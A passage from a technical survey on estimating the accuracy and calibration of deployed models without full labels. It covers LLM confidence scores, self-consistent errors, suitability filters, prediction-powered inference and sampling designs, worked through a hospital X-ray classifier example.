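In May 2026, Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, compared trained predictors with "zero-shot" signals, which need no labelled examples. The test used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The trained predictor was a logistic regression on an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each model, it learned from 1,000 graded answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects. Nguyen then tested it on 931 to 999 other MMLU-Pro questions per model and on 500 questions from TriviaQA, which asks for short free-text answers. The best zero-shot signal was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The table gives the AUROCs:

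| Model | Token probability, MMLU-Pro | Trained predictor, MMLU-Pro | Token probability, TriviaQA | Trained predictor, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.714 | 0.664 | 0.828 | 0.564 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.800 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 0.562 |

On familiar questions, token probability was clearly better for Qwen and about equal for the other two models. On TriviaQA, the trained predictor was close to chance.

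Nguyen's explanation is that the predictor had learned which MMLU-Pro questions are easy. Only 16% of law questions, for example, were answered correctly. A predictor trained on Qwen's results worked about as well for Llama and Mistral, which suggests that it had learned which questions are hard for all three models. That knowledge doesn't help with trivia questions. Token probability, by contrast, depends on the answer the model produced, so it can still be informative when the questions change.

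A predictor that uses only the question has a further weakness for monitoring, because it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score. If the vendor replaced the hospital's model with a worse one and staff kept asking the same questions, the average score would not change.

Nguyen gave the labels to a deliberately simple predictor, so the comparison does not show that labels are useless. *No Answer Needed* (2025) also predicts correctness from the question alone, but uses the language model's internal state after reading the question. Trained on TriviaQA, this predictor generalized to other datasets much better than predictors based on question embeddings. On GSM8K, however, a set of school mathematics problems, it stayed near chance. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) uses both the question and the response, and trains one predictor on graded answers from eight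 language models so that it can also judge other models.

Nguyen's study tests only how well the scores rank answers. The formula that converts the average log-probability to a scale from 0 to 1 uses constants chosen for convenience, so averaging the scores does not give an estimate of accuracy. The grading is also somewhat noisy, since two language models acting as judges disagreed on 13 of 100 sampled answers.

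### Calibrating on unlabelled questions

Self-consistency needs no labels, so it can serve as a substitute for them. This is the approach of Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. Their method, BASC, is for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps and are expensive to run repeatedly. It works as follows:

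1. For each unlabelled question, generate two answers and record 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
2. Compute a score from the first answer only. This can be its token probability, or the output of a small predictor trained on the matches from half of the questions.
3. Fit an increasing step function from scores to matches, using questions that played no part in training the predictor.
4. In use, generate a single answer, compute its score and read the confidence off the step function.

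One match says little about one question. But if 100 questions have nearly the same score and 70 of the pairs match, their average self-consistency is about 70%. In symbols, with *B* for the match, *S* for the true self-consistency and *U* for the score,

E[*B* | *U*] = E[*S* | *U*]

so the step function learns self-consistency without measuring it for any single question.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine models with up to 14 billion parameters on two mathematics datasets, and six of them on three sets of factual questions, which makes 36 pairs of model and dataset. The averages over all pairs were:

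| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 19.7 points | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 26.8 points | 0.635 |
| BASC with token probability | 6.9 points | 0.647 |
| BASC with a trained predictor, two answers per question | 8.3 points | 0.685 |
| Self-consistency from 100 answers to every test question | 9.0 points | 0.836 |
| The same two-stage method trained on correctness labels | 5.1 points | 0.732 |

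BASC needed 800 generated answers for calibration and removed more than half of the calibration error, but it still ranked answers much less well than using 100 repeated answers did. Stated confidence did far worse here than in Meyer and colleagues' small test, so its quality evidently varies widely between models and tasks.

These tests measure calibration and ranking. One test by Zollo and colleagues is closer to the monitoring question. They let the model abstain on its least certain answers, then compared average confidence with accuracy separately for the accepted and rejected answers. BASC's average confidence followed accuracy much more closely than that of the other single-answer methods. In that test, the calibration questions came from the same dataset as the test questions. When the calibration questions came from other languages or datasets, the ECE of BASC with a trained predictor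 averaged 11.0 points, compared with 17.5 for raw token probability.

### Errors that repeat

BASC comes with a mathematical guarantee, but only that its confidence approaches self-consistency as the number of calibration questions grows. For a whole batch,

accuracy − average confidence = (accuracy − average self-consistency) + (average self-consistency − average confidence)

BASC makes the last bracket small. Nobody can measure the first bracket without labels, and it is large when a model is consistently wrong. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their results, even self-consistency from 100 answers had an ECE of 14.4 points on factual questions, compared with 3.7 on mathematics.

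Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 1,000 questions concern one drug, and the model gives the same correct dose every time. On the other 900, self-consistency and accuracy are both 80%, so both are 82% overall. If the recommended dose then changes and the model keeps giving the old one, accuracy drops to 72% while average self-consistency stays at 82%. Self-consistency depends only on the questions and the model, so it cannot reveal a concept shift like this one, in which only the correct answers change.

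Such errors are common enough to matter. Meyer and colleagues generated three more answers to each question. All three supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. In a larger study, *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted self-consistent errors, where 15 further answers all mean the same as the original wrong one, in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer other errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. If inconsistent errors fell from 30% of answers to 10% and self-consistent ones stayed at 10%, the share of errors that checking for agreement cannot detect would double from a quarter to a half. The models date from 2024, so the pattern may differ in today's strongest ones.

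Tan and colleagues then measured how well several scores separate right answers from each kind of error, with four models and two datasets:

| Score | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Predictor trained on internal states, same dataset | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

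The result in the first row is almost true by definition, since errors chosen for their perfect agreement have very low entropy. The other two rows are more informative because those scores don't use repeated answers and still do worse.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a predictor trained on a second model's internal state raised the AUROC on these errors in every test. However, AUROC measures ranking, and both predictors learned from labelled answers.

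### What a labelled evaluation set adds

Anyone who deploys a language model should first have tested it on labelled questions. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, use those questions a second time. For each new question, they find the 20 most similar labelled ones and record which of them the model got right. They combine this record with existing scores, such as stated confidence and semantic entropy, and train a logistic regression or a random forest to predict whether the new answer is right. The results for GPT-4.1 were:

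| Dataset | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, trained classifier | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, after temperature scaling | ECE, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSense QA | 0.743 | 0.770 | 6.9 points | 2.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.774 | 32.2 points | 1.6 points | 2.9 points |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.911 | 2.1 points | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.782 | 32.5 points | 18.3 points | 4.0 points |

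Across three sizes of GPT-4.1, the trained classifier ranked answers best in 11 of 12 cases, but only part of this advantage came from the labels. On SimpleQA, semantic scores based on 20 extra answers per question reached 0.769 without any labels, while the trained classifier reached only 0.667 without those scores. Labels made a bigger difference to calibration, and using them to fit a single temperature was often enough. On Natural Questions, this cut the ECE from 32.2 points to 1.6.

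This result is compatible with Nguyen's finding that labels added nothing, because Nguyen's predictor had to replace the zero-shot scores, while Mbacke and colleagues' classifier takes them as inputs and learns how much weight to give them. Mbacke and colleagues always trained and tested on the same dataset, so they measured ranking and calibration without a shift. The record of similar questions is the kind of information that failed to carry over in Nguyen's test, and a temperature fitted to one set of questions may not suit another.

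### Estimating the accuracy of a whole batch

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) directly test whether a language model's confidence scores can stand in for accuracy on unlabelled data. They compute the entropy of the 20 most likely choices for every token, then summarise each answer's entropies with ten statistics, such as the mean and maximum. A random forest trained on labelled answers converts these statistics into a probability that the answer is correct. The average probability over a batch is the accuracy estimate.

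They used nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten sets of science and mathematics questions. The random forest learned from two of the sets and estimated accuracy on the other eight. One training pair combined very easy and very hard questions, and the other used two sets of medium difficulty. Results for five of the models:

| Model | Mean error, easy and hard | Correlation, easy and hard | Mean error, medium | Correlation, medium |
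|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 3 points | 0.99 | 9 points | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7 points | 0.98 | 13 points | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 points | 0.97 | 13 points | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 points | 0.90 | 17 points | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 points | 0.83 | 19 points | 0.94 |

The correlations make the estimates look more accurate than they are, partly because the question sets range from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. For GPT-OSS 20B, the medium pair had both a higher correlation and a larger error than the other pair. Only Phi-3.5-Mini's estimates had an average error below the 5-point drop that the safety officer will accept.

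The choice of labelled data mattered more than the choice of predictor. With one training set, the median error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, and with four sets it was 6 to 16. Average thresholded confidence, with an answer's maximum entropy as the score, had a lower median error overall than the random forest, at 8 points against 13. Both had a median error of 9 points when the training data combined easy and hard questions.

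The study also found that the error of the batch estimates was almost unrelated to how well the random forest ranked single answers (R² below 0.1). Memoli Buffa and Del Corro suggest that the individual probabilities were noisy but roughly calibrated, so the noise cancelled out in the average. A score with a mediocre AUROC may therefore still help the head of department monitor accuracy.

Their last test used real requests to chatbots, sorted into 11 categories such as creative writing. The requests have no reference answers, so GPT-5.4-Mini rated each response from 1 to 10, and the random forest learned to predict those ratings. The forest predicted each category after training on the other ten. For four of the nine models, predicted and actual ratings had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.91 across the categories. For the other five, the correlation was between −0.22 and 0.54, too weak to distinguish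 from chance with 11 data points. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also subtracted the average of the training categories from each prediction, so this test shows whether the method finds the weaker categories, not whether it gets the overall level right.

A high correlation on the benchmark questions did not predict a high correlation on the chatbot requests. For the 3-billion-parameter version of Ministral 3, the correlation was 0.98 on science and mathematics after training on easy and hard questions, but −0.22 on the chatbot requests.

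## Alarms and small labelled samples on live data

The safety officer has to decide whether the X-ray classifier's accuracy has fallen below the 75% limit, perhaps before any live labels exist. Pouget and colleagues designed their suitability filter for this decision. The filter uses only scores, so its errors stay within the stated rate only if those scores still relate to accuracy in the same way on the live data. A few hundred live labels can show whether this is true.

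### How the suitability filter decides

The filter of Pouget and colleagues has four steps:

1. Compute 12 signals for every prediction, including confidence, entropy, the largest logit and the logit margin.
2. Fit a logistic regression that turns these signals into a probability that the prediction is correct. This step uses labelled source data set aside for the purpose.
3. Average this probability over the source test data and over the live data.
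4. Test whether the live average is lower than the source average by more than the margin *m*.

The last step is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The test assumes that accuracy has fallen too far unless the data show otherwise. If they don't, the filter returns "inconclusive", which may mean that the classifier has got worse or that the sample is too small.

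Suppose the estimated probabilities average 80% on 1,000 source X-rays and 77% on 10,000 live ones, with a standard deviation of 20 points in both groups. A margin of 5 points sets the limit at 75%, so the live average is 2 points above it. The standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.7 points, which puts the live average about three standard errors above the limit. A test at the 5% level requires 1.65, so the filter returns "suitable".

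Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on satellite images, microscope images of cells and online comments. They set the margin to zero, so "suitable" was the right answer only if the classifier was at least as accurate on the live data as on the source data.

| Live data | Correct decisions | Wrongly "suitable", when accuracy had fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, same years as training | 81.8% | 2.7% |
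| Satellite images, later years | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| Cell images, same experiments as training | 100% | 0% |
| Cell images, new experiments | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Online comments | 93.3% | 0.2% |

On satellite images, accuracy fell by more than 3 points in 8,400 of nearly 29,000 runs, and the filter never returned "suitable" in any of those 8,400. The evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests, because they all come from three trained networks and 46 overlapping groups of images. The 91.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because accuracy had fallen almost 75% of the time on the later images, so a filter that always returned "inconclusive" would have been right that often.

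Using many signals added little on these images. The largest logit alone also gave 91.9% correct decisions on the later years, with fewer wrong "suitable" results. But the choice of signal matters, because with only the standard deviation of the logits, the filter wrongly returned "suitable" in 81% of the runs where accuracy had fallen.

### Where its error control comes from

A test at the 5% level should wrongly return "suitable" at most 5% of the time. Pouget and colleagues prove that this holds for the filter if one replaces the margin *m* with

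*m*′ = *m* + δ<sub>source</sub> − δ<sub>live</sub>

where each δ is the average estimated probability minus the true accuracy. If the live average in the example is 77% but true accuracy is 70%, δ<sub>live</sub> is 7 points. With δ<sub>source</sub> at zero, the corrected margin is −2 points, so the live average would have to be above 82% to pass. Without the correction, the filter calls a classifier suitable that is 5 points below the limit.

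Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that they can offer no guarantee without knowing these errors. On later satellite images, the estimates were often too high. This did little harm in the main tests, where the margin was zero, because the overestimate was usually smaller than the real fall in accuracy, so the estimated accuracy still fell. With a positive margin, an overestimate of that size can hide a fall larger than the margin. If accuracy falls by 10 points and the estimate is 6 points too high, the estimated fall is only 4 points, which passes a margin of 5. In a separate experiment with a 5-point margin, miscalibration raised the rate of wrong "suitable" results.

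They therefore recommend that the classifier's owner regularly collect a small labelled sample from the user and measure δ<sub>live</sub>.

### What 400 live labels show

Suppose the hospital picks 400 of its 10,000 live X-rays at random and radiologists establish the right answer for each. The classifier is right on 280, or 70%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 400) = 4.5 points

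so live accuracy is probably between 65.5% and 74.5%. This rules out the 79% from average confidence, but neither the 73% from difference of confidences nor the 69% from average thresholded confidence. The interval is valid under any kind of shift, including concept shift, because the labels come from the live data. The proof that accuracy is not identifiable applies only to unlabelled data.

The whole interval is below the safety officer's limit of 75%, though only just. It is less clear whether accuracy has fallen by more than 5 points since validation. The validated accuracy of 80% has its own margin of 2.5 points, so the estimated fall is 10 points with a margin of 5.1, and the true fall could be slightly under 5 points.

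Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. At an accuracy of 70%, a margin of 5 points needs 323 labels and a margin of 2 points needs 2,017. For a yes-or-no decision, the number depends on how far the true accuracy is from the limit. The table shows how many random labels give an 80% chance of proving that accuracy is below 75%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level:

| True accuracy | Labels needed |
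|---|---|
| 65% | 125 |
| 70% | 483 |
| 73% | 2,948 |

A few hundred labels can therefore reveal a serious failure, but a classifier just below the limit may go undetected.

### Prediction-powered inference

So far the estimate ignores the other 9,600 X-rays, for which the hospital has scores but no labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources of information. For accuracy, their method averages the score over the unlabelled data and subtracts its mean error on the labelled data:

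estimated accuracy = average score on unlabelled data − average of (score − correctness) on labelled data

Suppose average confidence is 79% on the unlabelled X-rays and 78% on the 400 labelled ones. Accuracy on the labelled ones is 70%, so confidence there is 8 points too high. Subtracting those 8 points from 79% gives an estimated accuracy of 71% on the unlabelled X-rays. The estimate is a point higher than the accuracy on the labelled X-rays because those happened to have slightly lower confidence.

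Difference of confidences makes the same correction but takes the mean error from the validation X-rays, which may not resemble the live ones. Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled and unlabelled data to come from the same distribution, which random selection from the live data ensures. Pouget and colleagues' corrected margin has the same effect, since it subtracts the measured overestimate from each average before comparing the averages. The test also has to allow for sampling error in the measured overestimate.

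Any score can be used, as long as it wasn't fitted to the labels used for the correction. If the score is 30 points too high everywhere, the correction removes all 30. A bad score makes the estimate less precise, but the interval stays valid.

It can, however, make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the score by a coefficient λ:

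estimated accuracy = accuracy on labelled data + λ × (average score on unlabelled data − average score on labelled data)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 removes the score from the estimate. Any λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate.

### How much a score is worth

The best λ and the resulting gain follow from a short calculation. Let σ<sub>C</sub> be the standard deviation of correctness, σ<sub>S</sub> that of the score, and *r* the correlation between the two across single predictions. If the unlabelled pool is large, its average score has almost no sampling error, so with *n* labels

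variance = (σ<sub>C</sub>² − 2λ*r*σ<sub>C</sub>σ<sub>S</sub> + λ²σ<sub>S</sub>²) / *n*

This is smallest when λ = *r*σ<sub>C</sub>/σ<sub>S</sub>, and then

variance = (1 − *r*²) × σ<sub>C</sub>² / *n*

The labels alone give a variance of σ<sub>C</sub>²/*n*, so the score reduces it by the factor 1 − *r*². For 400 labels and an accuracy of 70%:

| Correlation *r* | Factor 1 − *r*² | Margin of error | Random labels that would give the same margin |
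|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 points | 400 |
| 0.24 | 0.94 | 4.4 points | 425 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.9 points | 533 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 3.2 points | 784 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.0 points | 2,105 |

The pool of 9,600 is large enough for these figures. At *r* = 0.5, its sampling error changes the factor from 0.75 to 0.76.

A correlation of 0.5 requires a fairly good score, such as one that splits the X-rays into two halves, with the classifier right on 93% of one half and 47% of the other. The hospital's own confidence scores look weaker. On the validation data, the three confidence levels give an *r* of only 0.24. At that correlation, the 9,600 unlabelled X-rays would be worth about 25 extra labels.

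*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of labels such a study needs to have a chosen chance of detecting an effect. These reduce to the classical formulas when the predictions are uninformative. For a score with *r* = 0.5, the factor above would reduce the 483 labels in the earlier table to about 362. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to a broader range of quantities for binary classifiers.

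### When the score makes the estimate worse

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic's claim that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data" holds only as the number of labels grows without limit, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch*. In practice, one has to estimate λ from the same few labels, and errors in the estimate add variance. For data that follow a bell curve, they prove that the method beats the labels alone only if the size of the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.05 for 400 labels and 0.24 for 20. This threshold is a rule of thumb for accuracy, because correctness takes only the values 0 and 1.

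The intervals can also be too narrow. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81, intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the labels in half, choosing λ on one half and computing the estimate on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. This removes the bias but needs a somewhat higher correlation, 0.35 for 20 labels. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) instead uses ridge regression to make the estimate of λ less erratic.

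These problems are minor with 400 labels, but they matter for a hospital that wants a separate estimate for each disease or scanner and has perhaps 20 labels for each.

### Choosing which X-rays to label

A hospital can also use the scores before labelling, to decide which X-rays to send to the radiologists. In stratified sampling, it divides the live X-rays into groups by score, labels a random sample from each and weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the live data. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) is an early study of this approach using only the classifier's outputs.

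The simplest version, proportional allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its size. Neyman allocation gives more labels to groups where correctness varies more, because their accuracy is harder to estimate. The number of labels is proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation of correctness. Here is the effect for the score that splits the X-rays into halves with accuracies of 93% and 47%:

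| How the hospital allocates 400 labels | Upper half | Lower half | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 200 | about 200 | 4.5 points |
| Proportional | 200 | 200 | 3.9 points |
| Neyman, with the right accuracies | 135 | 265 | 3.7 points |
| Neyman, if the hospital believes the upper half is 99.9% accurate | 24 | 376 | 5.7 points |

Proportional allocation gives the same margin as prediction-powered inference with this score, so the hospital gains little by combining them. Neyman allocation does slightly better if the assumed accuracies are right. If the classifier is overconfident, Neyman allocation assigns too few labels to the predictions with the hidden errors, and the estimate is worse than one from a simple random sample.

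*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) compared these designs on a wide range of image datasets, with CLIP as the classifier and each dataset divided into ten groups. Stratifying by scores from a larger, more accurate version of CLIP reduced the variance about tenfold on some datasets and not at all on others. By the formula above, a tenfold reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, far higher than the hospital could expect from its own classifier's confidence. Proportional allocation was never worse than simple random sampling, but Neyman allocation sometimes was.

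Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation but warn that all these gains may shrink on data unlike the training data, which is what the hospital has. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) sample labels in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after using the predictions, rather than by fixed groups. They also choose which of several predictors to run on each item, so that labels and predictions share one budget.

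If the hospital already uses selective prediction, a radiologist labels every rejected X-ray, so that stratum is complete and all the extra labels can go to accepted X-rays. At the second hospital described earlier, labelling 160 of the 8,000 accepted X-rays would give an estimated overall accuracy of about 67%, with a margin of 5.8 points. A simple random sample of 160 from all 10,000 would have a margin of 7.3 points.

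### Labels that arrive late

Because confirmed diagnoses can take weeks, a sample drawn in January may not produce an estimate until March, and that estimate describes January.

The hospital could estimate March's accuracy by subtracting January's overconfidence from March's average confidence. This is the difference of confidences method, with January's data in place of the validation data. It is probably more accurate than the original version, because less has changed since January than since validation. But it still assumes overconfidence has stayed the same, so the interval for January's accuracy does not apply to March.

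Early labels may also be unrepresentative. If doctors confirm obvious cases of pneumonia within days and wait weeks on doubtful ones, the early labels come mostly from easy X-rays. The hospital should choose the 400 X-rays when the classifier makes its predictions and keep track of the missing labels. Suppose 300 labels have arrived and the classifier is right on 225 of them, or 75%. Accuracy on the full sample could be anywhere from 56% to 81%, depending on the other 100.

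A radiologist could read the sample immediately instead of waiting for a confirmed diagnosis. The estimate would then measure how often the classifier agrees with the radiologist, which may differ from how often it is right.

### Learning where the classifier fails

An accuracy of 70% doesn't tell the radiologist which predictions to distrust. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use live labels to find out. Their method leaves the old classifier unchanged and produces prediction sets, the lists of labels described earlier:

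1. Split the live labels at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, record whether the classifier was right, and train a second model, the audit model, to predict this. Its inputs can include the image, the classifier's confidence and the 2018 trust score.
3. Use the audit model to revise the classifier's probabilities. With two classes, if the classifier predicts "tumour" and the audit model gives it a 60% chance of being right, the probabilities become 60% for tumour and 40% for healthy.
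4. On the second part, set a threshold so that the prediction sets contain the right label at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee in the last step holds even if the audit model is poor, because the labels come from the live distribution. But it holds only on average over all live inputs. If 10% of the images were unfamiliar, a classifier could meet the guarantee by covering every familiar image and missing every unfamiliar one. The audit model is meant to give larger sets to the inputs on which the classifier is likely to fail.

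Zhou and colleagues tested this on tissue images, using a classifier trained at one hospital. In the live data, 90% of the images came from that hospital and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 live labels, ordinary prediction sets met the 90% coverage target overall but missed the right label much more often on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited sets included the right label more often on those images and were about the same size on average. Retraining the whole classifier on the same labels gave unnecessarily large sets that did not distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

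An audit model trained on very few labels is weak, and splitting the labels makes the shortage worse. The hospital would have the same problem if it used the audit model as the score in prediction-powered inference. If it used 200 of its 400 labels for training, the remaining 200 would match the precision of all 400 only if the audit model's correlation with correctness reached 0.71. Zhou and colleagues also leave a version for continuously changing data to later work.

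### How often to repeat the check

A labelled sample describes the period it came from, so the hospital has to repeat the check as its data change. Each repeat is another chance for a false alarm. If accuracy never changes and the hospital runs an independent test at the 5% level every month, there is up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Pouget and colleagues suggest standard corrections for repeated tests.

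*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for continuous use. At each step, the monitor receives a few labelled and many unlabelled inputs, and uses prediction-powered inference to update a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the source error rate plus a tolerated increase. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen value, however often anyone checks the result.

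In their main test, they added more and more noise to CIFAR-10 images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The average error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test. Most of the benefit therefore came from having labels. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a fairly high 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would delay the alarm.

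Because such a monitor averages accuracy since the start, it is slow to detect a drop after a long good period. If the classifier is 80% accurate for a year and then drops to 65%, the running average takes another six months to fall to 75%. Restarting the average every quarter would shorten the delay, but the permitted false alarms would have to be divided among the restarts.

No single interval between checks suits every hospital. For gradual change, a rough rule is

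time until the next result ≤ (lower end of the interval − limit) / (fastest plausible fall per month)

Suppose 400 labels show an accuracy of 82%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points, and experience suggests that accuracy falls by at most 1 point a month. The lower end of the range is 78.2%, which could fall to 75% in 3.2 months, so the hospital needs the next result by then. If labels take two months to arrive, it has to draw the next sample after about five weeks. With 900 labels, the margin would be 2.5 points, and the next sample could wait two and a half months.

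If the average score or the images change between scheduled checks, the hospital has good reason to check accuracy early, but it still needs the scheduled checks when scores are stable. After a sudden change, such as a new scanner, a new group of patients or a new definition of pneumonia, the hospital needs a new labelled sample immediately.
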